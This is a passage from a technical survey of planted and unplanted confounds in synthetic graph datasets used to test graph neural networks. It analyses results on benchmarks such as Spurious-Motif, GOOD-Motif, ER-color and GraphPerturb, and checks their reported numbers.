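DIR had the best score in every column, which Wu and colleagues credit to its finding the intended part of the graph. That is doubtful as a full explanation, because DIR beats ERM by 6.3 points at b = 0.9 but also by 4.0 points on balanced data, where there is no planted correlation to remove. Something else must account for those 4 points, possibly data augmentation, since recombining pieces gives the network more varied graphs to train on. DIR without the variance term still recombines pieces, and it keeps more than half of the gain over ERM at every bias strength.

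The comparison with IRM is weak for a different reason. Wu and colleagues used random groups of training graphs as IRM's environments, and b is about the same in all of them. IRM therefore had almost no variation between environments to learn from, so its scores here are poor evidence of how it performs when environments differ.

### Low accuracy without a shortcut

The strangest result in the table is ERM's 42.99% accuracy on balanced data, where there is no competing confound. Guessing would give 33.3%, and always recognising the motif would give 100%. By the formula above, 42.99% corresponds to recognising the motif in about one test graph in seven.

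ERM scores 43.0% on balanced data and 33.6% at b = 0.9, a drop of 9.4 points. Its balanced score was only 9.7 points above chance, so it lost nearly all of that margin, and the small drop doesn't show that the bias has a small effect. A network that started at 90% could have lost far more. With a baseline this low, the dataset can hardly measure how strongly a network relies on the base.

Part of the shortfall probably comes from the size of the test graphs. Wu and colleagues included larger bases in the test set to make it differ more from the training data. The training graphs have 25.4 nodes on average and the test graphs have 88.7, but the motifs are the same size in both. A house motif has five nodes, which is about 20% of an average training graph and 6% of an average test graph.

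This matters because the network used mean pooling, which averages the node states. Suppose one entry in the final node states is 1 on the nodes of a house and 0 elsewhere. After pooling, it is about 0.20 in training and 0.06 at test. A final layer that learned to predict "house" when this entry exceeds 0.1 will miss most houses in the test set. Sum pooling would keep the entry at 5 in both cases, but the base nodes' contribution to the other entries would grow about fourfold.

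There are other possible explanations. The nodes had random numbers as features, so the network had to detect structure through noise. The architecture may also have mattered. Wu and colleagues used a Local Extremum GNN, which compares each node's state with those of its neighbours. They stopped training when accuracy on the validation set had not improved for five epochs (passes through the training data). The validation graphs had no planted correlation, so validation favoured networks that use the motif, as in the GALA experiments. But these graphs averaged 26.1 nodes, so they could not help to select a network that performs well on larger graphs.

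### GOOD-Motif

Separating the effect of the bias from the effect of size requires varying one while holding the other fixed. *GOOD* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of 11 graph datasets, does this with GOOD-Motif, a new version of the task that keeps the same three motifs and adds two bases, the star and the path. Its splits vary either the type of base or the size of the graph, by covariate shift or by concept shift.

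A covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs P(X) between training and test but leaves P(Y | X) the same, while a concept shift changes P(Y | X). Here, a concept shift changes the relation between the label and one feature, P(Y | base) or P(Y | size). The label's distribution given the whole graph stays fixed, because the motif always determines the label. Gui and colleagues point out that a concept shift always brings some covariate shift with it. For example, once houses stop appearing mainly on wheels, graphs with a house and a wheel become rarer.

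The table shows the four splits and the accuracy of a GIN trained with ERM, averaged over ten runs. "Familiar" means new graphs from the training distribution.

| Split | Training graphs | Test graphs | Familiar | Test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, covariate | Wheels, trees and ladders, unrelated to the label | Paths only | 92.60 | 68.66 | 23.9 |
| Base, concept | House with wheel, cycle with tree, crane with ladder in 95–99% of cases | The same bases, unrelated to the label | 92.02 | 81.44 | 10.6 |
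| Size, covariate | Three smaller size ranges, unrelated to the label | Largest size range | 92.28 | 51.74 | 40.5 |
| Size, concept | Size closely tied to the label | Size unrelated to the label | 91.73 | 70.75 | 21.0 |

The largest drop, 40.5 points, occurs in a split with no planted confound. Size is unrelated to the label in training, so this failure is not a shortcut by the definitions used here. Ahuja and colleagues' small classifier failed similarly, making errors only when S was outside its training range.

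The base-concept split is the closest to Spurious-Motif but lacks the change in graph size. Its planted correlation averages about 97%, stronger than b = 0.9, yet ERM reached 81.44% on the test graphs. A network that used only the base would have scored about 33%, so a strong correlation between base and label does not by itself reduce a GNN's accuracy to chance. The two experiments also differ in other ways, including the architecture, so the gap between 81.44% and 33.61% doesn't isolate the effect of size. But together with the 40.5-point drop, it makes size a likely cause of much of the trouble in Spurious-Motif.

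On familiar graphs in the base-covariate split, seven of the eight methods that Gui and colleagues tested scored between 92.60% and 92.68%. Such close agreement suggests that the data limit accuracy to about this level, although a label that depends only on the motif should allow 100%. If so, 92% or 93% is a better reference point for the test scores than 100%.

Methods with access to the environments gained little. In the base-concept split, the training graphs come from three environments, with correlations of 99%, 97% and 95%. VREx, which penalises differences in error between environments, scored 81.56% and IRM 80.71%, compared with 81.44% for ERM. This is unsurprising, because a network that follows the base has error rates of about 1%, 3% and 5% in the three environments, a variance of only 0.00027. The environments do differ, as the variation-sufficiency condition requires, but the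 differences a penalty can act on are very small.

DIR did worse than ERM on all four splits. On the base-concept split, which is closest to the dataset Wu and colleagues built for DIR, it scored 72.14%, more than 9 points below ERM. Gui and colleagues attribute its results on the covariate splits to the fact that DIR recombines pieces it has already seen and cannot produce a new kind of base. That doesn't explain the concept splits, where the bases are the same in training and test.

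A later method, OODA, does try to produce new bases. In *Mitigating Graph Covariate Shift via Score-Based Out-of-Distribution Augmentation*, Wang, Chang and Lin (2024) trained a diffusion model, which learns to generate graphs by removing noise step by step. They steered it towards graphs that are unlikely under the training distribution but still belong to a chosen class. Adding these graphs to the training data raised accuracy from 68.66% to 75.25% on the base-covariate split and from 51.74% to 60.81% on the size-covariate split.

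OODA's gain on new bases may have little to do with exploring unfamiliar graphs. Accuracy was still 74.57% when the method steered towards a class without pushing away from the training distribution, but it was 66.25%, slightly below ERM, when the method only pushed away. DropNode, a much simpler augmentation, also reached 74.55%, and scores varied by about 4 to 6 points between runs. On larger graphs, OODA's average is more clearly ahead of the next-best method's 55.85%, but OODA's results varied by nearly 8 points. DropEdge, which deletes random edges, scored only 45.08% on new bases. Deleting one edge of a cycle turns it into a path, so this kind of augmentation can destroy the property the model is meant to learn.

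### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Spurious-Motif is still in use, and the best scores are now far above those of 2022. *TopInG* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) ranks edges by importance and builds up the graph in that order. Its training objective rewards a clear difference in connected components and cycles between the part added early, which should be the motif, and the part added late. *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds on GSAT, an earlier method that learns a weight for each edge. It feeds the weighted graph back into the same network for another round of scoring and multiplies the two sets of weights, so an edge can't gain importance. It then fine-tunes the network to give consistent weights across rounds.

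Both groups tested their methods on more than one type of network. CINPP passes messages through rings as well as along edges, and PNA combines several ways of aggregating neighbours' states.

| Method | Source | Network | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT | Xin and colleagues | GIN | 47.45 | 43.57 | 45.39 |
| TopInG | Xin and colleagues | GIN | 52.22 | 54.46 | 50.21 |
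| GSAT | Xin and colleagues | CINPP | 74.70 | 70.41 | 65.90 |
| TopInG | Xin and colleagues | CINPP | 79.30 | 75.46 | 77.68 |
| Self-reflection, fine-tuned | Cai and colleagues | GIN | 54.11 | 49.16 | 42.47 |
| Self-reflection, fine-tuned | Cai and colleagues | PNA | 69.16 | 69.81 | 59.44 |

The choice of network affects the score more than the choice of method. Moving from GIN to CINPP raises GSAT's score by 20 to 27 points, while replacing GSAT with TopInG on the same network adds 5 to 12. This may be because CINPP detects the motif better. Cycles and houses both contain rings, and CINPP handles a ring as a unit. Which cue is easier to learn therefore depends on the network as well as the dataset, and reliance on the base in one architecture may not carry over to another.

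TopInG's scores on CINPP also do not decline steadily as b increases. If the base caused most of its remaining errors, they should become more common as the correlation gets stronger. The missing 20 to 25 points probably have some other cause, and the larger test graphs are again an obvious candidate. Cai and colleagues attribute the benchmark's difficulty to its spurious correlations, which is consistent with the effect of b within some rows of the table but not with the low scores on balanced data.

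The baseline varies nearly as much as the methods do. *Subgraph Aggregation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (2024) has its own ERM results, and Wang and colleagues, who proposed DivIL, trained a plain GIN and a plain GCN:

| ERM baseline | Balanced | b = 0.9 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, Local Extremum GNN | 42.99 | 33.61 | 9.4 |
| *Subgraph Aggregation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* | 59.26 | 36.89 | 22.4 |
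| Wang and colleagues, GIN | 47.80 | 44.11 | 3.7 |
| Wang and colleagues, GCN | 58.51 | 44.67 | 13.8 |

Estimates of how much a planted correlation of 0.9 hurts ordinary training range from 4 to 22 points. The 4-point drop is within the noise, since GIN's score on balanced data has a standard deviation of 8 points. The two networks in the DivIL paper score almost 11 points apart on balanced data, where the base can't help either of them. At b = 0.9, both networks, with no measure against shortcuts, beat the 39.87% that DIR scored in 2022.

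Papers still use that old DIR score as a point of comparison. Cai and colleagues list 39.87% for DIR at b = 0.9, and *Generative Risk Minimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (2025) lists the same figure. Xin and colleagues give 37.61% for DIR on a GIN. If a new method beats 39.87% on a stronger network, the whole gain may come from the network. For example, the best DivIL result at b = 0.9 is 66.85%, with a GCN and an extra module that extracts a subgraph. This is 27 points above DIR's published score. The same network and module scored 59.64% with an existing invariance objective but without DivIL's additions, so those additions account for about 7 of the 27 points.

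GOOD-Motif has standard splits, but its baseline results vary between papers too. *Raising the Bar in Graph OOD Generalization* (2025) reports 60.93% for ERM on new bases and 46.63% on larger graphs, 7.7 and 5.1 points below Gui and colleagues' results. DIR scores lower than ERM on new bases in the 2022 results but higher in the 2025 results. GOOD-Motif was still in use in October 2026, when *Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization* (2026) tested an encoder on the base-concept split. The encoder learned from graphs and their environment labels, without class labels, and a linear classifier then predicted the class from its output.

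The name "Spurious-Motif" now refers to more than one dataset. *USBD* (2026) and *ProtoGDA* (2026) use it for a pair of sets with 3,000 graphs each, one biased and one unbiased. In USBD every node has the same single feature, whereas Wu and colleagues used random features. Both papers study domain adaptation, so they train a model on the biased set (the source) and adapt it to the unbiased set (the target). Their scores can't be compared with those in the tables above, even at the same b. A fair comparison requires running ERM on the same graphs with the same network, and including the balanced setting, where any gain must come from something other than removing the planted shortcut.

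## Shortcuts planted in node features, and edges that carry no information

The confounds in Spurious-Motif and GOOD-Motif are structural, namely the type or size of the base graph. A generator can instead plant the confound in the node features while the label still depends on structure. It can also make the label depend only on the features, so that the edges are a distraction and a network performs best by ignoring them.

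### ER-color

Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*, built a dataset called ER-color in which one coloured node gives away the label. The generator works like this:

1. Draw 1,000 Erdős–Rényi graphs with 50 nodes each and an edge probability of 0.05. Give every node one of five colours at random.
2. Attach one of two small trees to each graph. The tree is the motif, and it fixes the label as 0 or 1.
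3. Use 70% of the graphs for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing.
4. In the training graphs only, add a purple node if the label is 0 and a cyan node if it is 1.

In Spurious-Motif at b = 0.9, the base predicts the wrong label for about 900 training graphs. In ER-color, the colour predicts the correct label for every training graph, so a rule based on colour has the same training error as a rule based on the tree. The ER-color test graphs contain no purple or cyan nodes, so a network that learned only the colour should score about 50% on them.

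Two other choices strengthen the effect, the first of which is how the colours are encoded. Each node's feature is a list with one position per colour, normally with a 1 for the node's own colour and 0 elsewhere. For purple and cyan, Younesian and colleagues used 100 instead of 1. When plain gradient descent trains a linear model, each step changes a weight in proportion to its feature's value, and the model multiplies the weight by that value again to compute the output. A purple node's contribution to the output therefore changes 100² = 10,000 times as much per step as a red node's. A network can fit the training labels by colour long before it has learned much about the trees.

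Second, Younesian and colleagues switched off early stopping, which ends training when validation accuracy no longer improves, because they wanted the reliance on colour to become fully visible. The validation graphs have no purple or cyan nodes, so early stopping would have favoured versions of the network that use the tree. The results are good evidence that a GNN can take this kind of shortcut, but they can't show how often it would do so with an ordinary encoding.

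### Training with explanations

ER-color serves as a test for XIGL, a method in which a person marks the nodes that the network should rely on. Training then penalises reliance on all the others. The measure of reliance on node j is its input gradient sⱼ, which is roughly how much the output changes when the node's features change slightly. With eⱼ = 1 for marked nodes and 0 for the rest, the network minimises

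classification error + λ · Σ (1 − eⱼ) · sⱼ² / Σ sⱼ².

The fraction is the share of the total squared gradient that comes from unmarked nodes. If a purple node has a gradient of 3, a tree node has 1 and all others have 0, the share is 9/10. Swapping the two gradients lowers it to 1/10. Halving every gradient leaves it at 9/10, so the network can't reduce the penalty by becoming equally less sensitive to every node.

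The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations over five seeds (random starting points for training). In the XIGL columns, every training graph had correct marks.

| Network | ER-color, ordinary training | ER-color, XIGL | CPatchMNIST, ordinary training | CPatchMNIST, XIGL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 60.40 ± 11.36 | 71.20 ± 20.73 | 26.28 ± 12.58 | 30.57 ± 2.90 |
| GIN | 52.93 ± 4.23 | 74.20 ± 21.18 | 0.20 ± 0.12 | 33.38 ± 1.13 |
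| GraphSAGE | 56.80 ± 14.24 | 70.53 ± 17.76 | 31.5 ± 6.85 | 30.68 ± 1.88 |
| GAT | 50.93 ± 4.21 | 74.27 ± 18.74 | 22.61 ± 3.93 | 25.25 ± 9.38 |

GraphSAGE has separate weights for a node and its neighbours, and GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour. On ER-color, GIN and GAT did no better than guessing after ordinary training. Guessing alone would produce a spread of about 4 points on 150 test graphs.

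XIGL raises all four averages by 11 to 23 points, but the standard deviations are about as large as the gains. If two of five runs reached 100% and the other three stayed at 50%, the average would be 70% and the standard deviation about 25 points. The XIGL results are fairly close to that pattern, so the method may work well in some runs and fail in others. The individual run scores would settle this.

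There is also no result for training graphs without purple and cyan nodes, so we can't say how much of the remaining error is due to colour. The task may be difficult even without a confound, because small trees can arise by chance in a random graph with an average degree of 2.45.

CPatchMNIST is built from images of handwritten digits. Its nodes are superpixels (patches of similar pixels), with edges between adjacent patches. In the training graphs, the colours of the top-left and bottom-right patches correspond to the digit, but in the test graphs they are random. A network that relied entirely on those colours would score about 10% on the test graphs, because there are ten digits.

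The 0.20% for GIN is therefore hard to believe. The network could score that low only by systematically avoiding the right answer, and random colours give it no way to do that. The figure may be a fraction that should read 20%, with a standard deviation of 12 points, which would be in line with the other networks. XIGL's gain for GIN would then be about 13 points instead of 33. However, Younesian and colleagues describe a sharp drop for GIN, and the paper doesn't give enough information to tell whether the figure is a misprint.

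Since marking every graph takes a lot of work, XIGL can also select a few graphs for a person to mark. Younesian and colleagues favour a rule that picks the graphs whose gradients are most concentrated on a few nodes, on the theory that a very confident explanation often points to a shortcut. For ER-color, they allowed 110 marked graphs and varied the number of added coloured nodes from 1 to 25. The rule beat random selection for only one of the four networks, GCN, at 64.0% against 58.1%, and even that difference may be due to chance, since the standard deviations were 14 and 21 points.

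### Coloured digits

GOOD-CMNIST, from the benchmark by Gui and colleagues, also uses superpixel digits, but colours the digits themselves. It has the same two kinds of split as GOOD-Motif, plus a version without any shift. The accuracies are for ERM.

| Split | Colours in training | Colours at test | Familiar graphs | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | Same as at test | Same as in training | 77.30 | – |
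| Covariate | Five, unrelated to the digit | One that never occurs in training | 77.96 | 28.60 |
| Concept | Ten, each highly correlated with one digit | The same ten, unrelated to the digit | 90.00 | 42.87 |

Two results on the concept split suggest that the network uses colour as a shortcut. Accuracy on familiar graphs is almost 13 points higher than in the version without a shift, so colour helps the network there. On the test graphs, where colour no longer helps, accuracy is 34 points lower than in the version without a shift. The network has still learned something about shape, because its test accuracy is 42.87% and colour alone would give 10%. If it classified a fraction m of the test graphs by shape, with 77.3% accuracy, and the rest by colour, then 0.773·m + 0.1·(1 − m) = 0.4287, which gives m ≈ 0.49.

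In the covariate split, colour had no relation to the label in training, so the fall to 28.60% comes from the network's sensitivity to a colour it has never seen, not from a shortcut. As with graph size in GOOD-Motif, an unfamiliar input lowered accuracy more than a misleading one.

Results for DIR, the method that tries to extract the intended subgraph, suggest a difference between colour and structural confounds. On the concept split, DIR scored 86.76% on familiar graphs and 22.69% at test, 20 points below ERM. On the covariate split, where colour does not help, it scored only 31.09% even on familiar graphs. Most of its 86.76% must therefore have come from colour. DIR probably relied on colour because the nodes that form the digit also carry the colour, so no choice of subgraph can remove the confound. In ER-color, by contrast, the purple node is separate from the tree, so a method could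 cut it out.

A second coloured dataset in the benchmark, GOOD-CBAS, has an easier intended property. It attaches 80 house motifs to a Barabási–Albert graph of 300 nodes, and the network predicts whether each node is at the top, middle or bottom of a house or in the base graph. Accuracy is 99.43% without a shift and 82.36% when colours that correlated with the label in training become random. This 17-point loss is half the loss on the digits. The result is consistent with the idea that easier properties protect against shortcuts, but the two tasks differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show this.

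### Labels among the features

The most direct feature confound is a copy of the label. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) adds such a copy to the node features of three real graphs: the citation networks Cora and OGBN-Arxiv, and Flickr, a network of images. The paper tests 24 measures of how similar two neural networks' internal states are, and one of its tests requires networks that rely on different features.

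Klabunde and colleagues added a class code to every node's features in node classification graphs. For a set share of the training nodes, the code gave the true class, and for the rest it gave a random class. At test, all the codes were random. In training, the code is right slightly more often than the set share, because a random code can match the true class by chance. Cora has seven classes, so if the random codes are drawn evenly from all of them, a share of 50% means the code is right for 0.5 + 0.5/7 ≈ 57% of the training nodes.

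Klabunde and colleagues trained networks with shares of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, then checked their test accuracy. Accuracy generally fell as the share rose, but not in clear steps, so they kept only the networks for 0%, 50% and 100%. This check is useful in any such experiment, because the strength of the planted correlation doesn't determine how much a network relies on it.

GraphSAGE was especially sensitive to the codes, which Klabunde and colleagues suggest may be due to how the architectures update a node's state. A GCN averages a node's features with those of its neighbours, so a node's own code makes up only a fifth of the result if it has four neighbours. GraphSAGE can weight the node's own features much more heavily than its neighbours'. The effect was weakest on Cora, probably because the networks could fit its training labels easily without the codes.

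The different training data also affected the networks' internal states. For GraphSAGE on Flickr, many of the similarity measures separated the three groups perfectly using only the states in the last hidden layer. Others did poorly, including two that perfectly distinguished the layers of a GraphSAGE network.

### The Sum task

In their Sum task, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues instead made the label depend only on the node features. Each graph has 20 nodes, each with 128 random numbers as features. The generator sums each feature over all the nodes, and the label is the sign of a fixed weighted combination of the 128 totals. The generator draws the edges from the Erdős–Rényi model with p = 0.5, independently of the features and the label.

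The edges are uncorrelated with the label, so they are not a confound. A network with separate weights for neighbours can ignore the edges by setting those weights to zero. A standard GCN can't do this, because it applies the same weights to a node and its neighbours.

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues trained the same network on the graphs as generated and on copies with all the edges removed. Its accuracy was 94.5% with the edges and 97.5% without them, with standard deviations below 1 point, so including the edges more than doubled the error rate. GIN, GAT and a graph transformer showed similar trends with different kinds of random edges, as did the basic network on a node-level version of the task.

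The network did better on regular graphs than on any other kind of graph with edges, even though it had not learned to ignore the edges. Its weights for neighbours were larger than its weights for the nodes themselves, as they were for the other kinds of graphs with edges.

### Why training uses the edges

To explain this, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues use the one-layer formula from earlier. The output is w₁·P + w₂·D, where P is the unweighted sum of the features and D is their sum weighted by degree. The label y is +1 or −1 and depends only on P, so the intended rule has w₂ = 0.

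Other weights may also classify all the training graphs correctly. A known theorem about gradient descent describes which ones it tends towards in such cases. Up to a common scale, they solve the problem

minimise w₁² + w₂², subject to y · (w₁·P + w₂·D) ≥ 1 for every training graph.

This is called a max-margin problem. The solution is the smallest pair of weights that puts every output on the correct side of zero by at least 1, and nothing in the problem specifically favours w₂ = 0.

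Suppose every node in every training graph has degree 5. Then D = 5P, and the output is (w₁ + 5w₂)·P. If w₁ + 5w₂ has to equal 1 to meet the margin, these are three of the options:

| w₁ | w₂ | w₁ + 5w₂ | w₁² + w₂² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1/5 | 1 | 0.040 |
| 1/26 | 5/26 | 1 | 0.038 |

The bottom row is the minimum. Using the edges requires much smaller weights than ignoring them, because the degree multiplies the features. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove that training on regular graphs of degree r always leads to w₂ = r·w₁, and w₂/w₁ converged to r in their experiments.

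All three rows make identical predictions on graphs of degree 5, so no amount of such data can favour the top row over the others.

### Regular graphs and stars

The learned weights are also harmless on regular graphs of any other degree. If the test graphs have degree r′, then D = r′·P, and the output is w₁·(1 + r·r′)·P. The factor 1 + r·r′ is positive, so the sign is still correct. The network still uses the edges, but on regular graphs they only rescale its output.

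On graphs with uneven degrees, the same weights can give the wrong answer. One example is a star whose centre is joined to 19 leaves. If the centre's feature is −1 and the leaves' features add up to 5, then P = 4 and the label is +1. But D = 19·(−1) + 5 = −14, so the weights in the bottom row give (4 − 5·14)/26 ≈ −2.5. These weights count the centre 16 times as much as a leaf, although the correct rule counts all nodes equally.

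The proof that extrapolation can fail works the same way. The network trains on infinitely many regular graphs, and the test graphs are stars with features from the same distribution. As the stars get larger, the centre increasingly determines the sign of the output but has less influence on the true sum. By the theorem, the error can be at least 25%, and the proof implies that it approaches 50%.

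Irregular training graphs would at least provide counterexamples to using D alone. In the Sum task, the average degree is 9.5 and the degrees vary by about 2, so D is only approximately proportional to P (D ≈ 9.5·P). A network that used only D would get the wrong sign for about 7% of the graphs. With limited data, a network can fit the training set while still putting a lot of weight on D, which may explain the extra errors. With unlimited data, the counterexamples would force w₂ towards zero. Regular training graphs contain no counterexamples, so a network trained on them can get every new regular graph right and still fail on stars.

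Bechler-Speicher and colleagues trained a network on graphs of degree 5 and tested it on other kinds. It scored 100% on regular and Erdős–Rényi graphs, 98.0% and 93.2% on two sets of Barabási–Albert graphs, and 75.9% on stars. The theory guarantees only the regular-graph result. With independent features centred on zero, as in the Sum task, the formula predicts about 93% for Erdős–Rényi graphs with p = 0.5 and 66% for 20-node stars. The test examples probably had sums further from zero, which would make them easier.

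They also give a condition under which the prediction stays correct. They write each node's degree as a common value r′ plus a deviation. If the deviations contribute less to the output in magnitude than the common part does, they can't change the output's sign. For the star above, with r′ = 1, the common part is 24/26 and the centre's 18 extra edges contribute −90/26, so the condition fails. In the experiment, every correctly classified graph met the condition. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because r′ can differ from graph to graph, and some value of r′ will satisfy the condition for almost any correct prediction.

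### Cliques and stars

In the datasets so far, only one of the two sources determines the label. Karn and Jensen (2025), in *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News*, generated graphs in which either source could be enough to determine it. They suspected that the accuracy of GNNs for detecting fake news came mostly from the text of the posts and little from how the news spread, and they wanted data in which they could control both.

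Graphs in one class are cliques, in which nearly every node has an edge to every other node, and graphs in the second class are stars. Each node has 32 numerical features. Karn and Jensen compared three GNNs with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that here averages the node features and doesn't use the edges.

| Version | Node features | MLP | GNNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Drawn from a different distribution for each class | Near-perfect | Near-perfect |
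| Permuted | The clean features, reassigned at random across all graphs | Chance | Fairly stable |
| Noisy | From the correct class with 80% probability | Below the GNNs | Above the MLP |
| Structure only | Random noise | Chance | Well above the MLP |

In the clean version, we can't tell from the scores alone whether a GNN uses the features or the edges. Permuting the features breaks their link to the label without changing the edges or the overall collection of features. The MLP falls to chance, as expected, and any accuracy the GNNs keep must come from structure.

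A GNN can learn from random noise because averaging affects the noise differently in the two classes. Suppose the random numbers have a standard deviation of 1. In a clique of 20 nodes, a simple GCN layer gives every node the average of 20 numbers, which has a standard deviation of 1/√20 ≈ 0.22. A leaf in a star gets the average of two numbers, its own and the centre's, which has a standard deviation of about 0.71. ReLU then sets negative values to zero, which leaves an average of about 0.09 for the clique and 0.28 for the leaf.

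This signal is noisy, since all the nodes in a clique share the same average. Karn and Jensen put the GNNs' advantage over the MLP at up to 20% when features are noisy or randomised. With the MLP at chance, that suggests the GNNs reach an accuracy of around 70% or less on the structure-only graphs. A clique of 20 nodes has 190 edges and a star has 19, so if every node had the feature 1, a network that sums neighbours' states could separate the classes by edge count alone. Random features therefore remove the information in the features and also make the structure harder to detect.

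Karn and Jensen plot accuracy during training for each version, which implies that they trained new networks on the permuted graphs. The result shows that GNNs can learn from the edges when the features are useless. It doesn't show whether a network trained on clean graphs relies on the edges or the features, which may be the easier cue. Testing that would require training on clean graphs and then either permuting the features only in the test set or giving the test cliques the features of stars.

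## Matching the classes on everything but the property

A researcher who plants a confound in a dataset knows where it is, but the dataset may also contain unplanned ones. The opposite strategy is to remove confounds by making the positive and negative graphs alike in everything except the intended property. The negatives are the hard part because a graph can lack a property in a huge number of ways, and the generator's choice among them affects what else differs between the classes.

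### Random negatives

The simplest method is to draw negatives at random from all the graphs that lack the property. Usman, Wang and colleagues did this for 16 properties of directed graphs in *A Study of the Learnability of Relational Properties* (2019). Each edge in these graphs runs from one node to another or from a node to itself (a loop), so a graph on n nodes can be written as a table of n² zeros and ones, with one entry for each possible edge. Usman and colleagues listed the positives with the Alloy Analyzer and added an equal number of random negatives.

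Random graphs usually look very different from the positives. For example, one of the 16 properties, "function", requires every node to have exactly one outgoing edge, so a function on 8 nodes has 8 edges. A graph drawn uniformly from all graphs on 8 nodes contains each of the 64 possible edges with probability 1/2, so it has 32 edges on average, with a standard deviation of 4. The rule "fewer than two edges per node" therefore separates these classes almost perfectly without checking any individual node.

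Usman and colleagues trained decision trees, simple classifiers that check one table entry at a time, on 10% of the graphs. The trees were at least 99% accurate on the other 90% for every property. Usman and colleagues then used software that counts the solutions of a logical formula to calculate how the same trees would do on every possible graph of that size. The calculation finished for 15 properties. For 12 of them, precision, the share of graphs classified as positive that are positive, was close to zero.

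Much of that collapse follows from how rare the positives are. Strict orders make up 6,129,859 of the 2⁴⁹ graphs on 7 nodes, or about one in 92 million. A classifier that wrongly accepted one random graph in a thousand would accept about 92,000 wrong graphs for every strict order. Low precision alone is therefore not evidence of a shortcut. But it does show that a random test set is a poor test of how a classifier handles negatives that resemble positives, because it contains hardly any of them.

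Adding more random negatives helped in at least one case. For antisymmetry (no two different nodes have edges in both directions), precision over all graphs rose from 0.46 to 0.97 when the training set went from equal numbers of positives and negatives to 99 negatives for every positive.

### The CLIP datasets

A generator can instead make each negative by editing a positive. Dasoulas, Dos Santos and colleagues (2019), in *Coloring Graph Neural Networks for Node Disambiguation*, did this to test their network, CLIP. They built three datasets of 1,000 undirected graphs with 20 nodes each:

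- **Connectivity:** start with two separate connected random graphs of 10 nodes each, then add one edge between them.
- **Bipartiteness:** start with a graph whose nodes form two sides, with edges only between the sides, then add an edge within one side.
- **Triangle-freeness:** start with a random graph without triangles, then add random edges until a triangle appears.

Every edit adds at least one edge, so the edited class has more edges on average, although Dasoulas and colleagues wrote that the edits leave structural characteristics other than the property being tested unchanged.

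This leak lets a classifier that only counts edges do slightly better than chance. In the connectivity dataset, the two halves have 90 possible edges in total, each present with probability 1/2. The edited class has the same distribution of edge counts, shifted up by one. The best cutoff on the edge count is then correct with probability 1/2 plus half the probability of the most common count. The most common count, 45, has a probability of about 0.084, so the cutoff is right 54.2% of the time. The same calculation for the bipartite graphs, assuming two sides of 10 nodes, gives 54.0%.

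| Method | Connectivity | Bipartiteness | Triangle-freeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge count alone (calculated) | 54.2 | 54.0 | – |
| GIN | 55.2 | 53.1 | 50.7 |
| CLIP, 1 colouring | 73.3 | 63.3 | 63.5 |
| CLIP, 16 colourings | 99.7 | 99.2 | 94.2 |

GIN's first two scores are about what edge count alone would give, but their standard deviations are more than 4 points, so they could also be chance. CLIP gives otherwise identical nodes different random colours, runs the network on several colourings and combines the results. It scores 99% on connectivity and bipartiteness, far more than edge count alone could give.

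The leak should be larger in the triangle dataset. At first, a new edge in such a sparse graph closes a triangle only about one time in six, so the edit usually adds several edges. GIN still scored at chance, which suggests that it did not use the available cue.

### GraphRandom and GraphPerturb

Random and edited negatives are easiest to compare when both are used to test the same properties. *Property-Driven Evaluation of GNN Expressiveness at Scale*, by Che, Yang and colleagues, tests GNNs this way on the 16 properties from the decision-tree study. Its GraphRandom family has random negatives, while its GraphPerturb family has near-miss negatives, which are made from a positive graph by the smallest edit that removes the property. Each family has 176 datasets, one for each property at each of 11 sizes, for a total of 352.

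The 11 sizes start at the base size, which is the largest at which Alloy can list every positive in a reasonable time. The base size is 5 nodes for reflexivity, 8 for function and 20 for equivalence. The other ten sizes increase by one node at a time, and no graph has more than 30 nodes.

For GraphPerturb, the generator makes each negative as follows:

1. Take a positive graph from Alloy, written as a table of n² zeros and ones.
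2. Flip one entry chosen at random, which adds or removes an edge.
3. Let Alloy check whether the new graph lacks the property. If it does, and it isn't already in the set of negatives, keep it and go on to the next positive.
4. Otherwise, try another entry. If n² attempts at flipping one entry all fail, start flipping two at a time.

Che and colleagues always trained at the base size and tested on the ten larger sizes. They averaged the ten accuracies, weighting each by the number of nodes per graph. For reflexivity, the test graphs had 6 to 15 nodes, so the weights ranged from 6/105 to 15/105. The classes are equally common, so guessing scores 0.5.

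| Name of the test | Negatives in training | Negatives at test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | Random | Random | Mostly high, and near-perfect for function-related properties |
| Sensitivity | Near misses | Near misses | From about 0.5 to about 1.0, depending on the property |
| Robustness | Random | Near misses | Lowest overall, and around 0.5 even for function-related properties |

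Che and colleagues combined ID-GNN-Fast, with five GIN layers, with nine pooling methods. *Identity-aware Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes how ID-GNN-Fast gives each node extra features, which count the walks of each length from 1 to K that start and end at that node. These counts let the network distinguish some graphs that 1-WL can't, such as the hexagon and the two triangles.

The results varied widely between properties, even when training and test graphs both had near-miss negatives:

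| Property | What it requires | Score on near misses after training on near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Surjectivity | Every node has an incoming edge | About 1.0 with nearly all pooling methods |
| Equivalence | Reflexive, symmetric and transitive | About 1.0 with two attention-based methods |
| Antisymmetry | No two different nodes have edges both ways | 0.77 at best |
| Transitivity | If u→v and v→w, then u→w | 0.65 at best |
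| Non-strict order | Reflexive, antisymmetric and transitive | 0.57 at best |
| Total order | A non-strict order that relates every two nodes | About 0.5 with all methods |
| Connex | Every two different nodes have an edge in at least one direction | About 0.5 with all methods |

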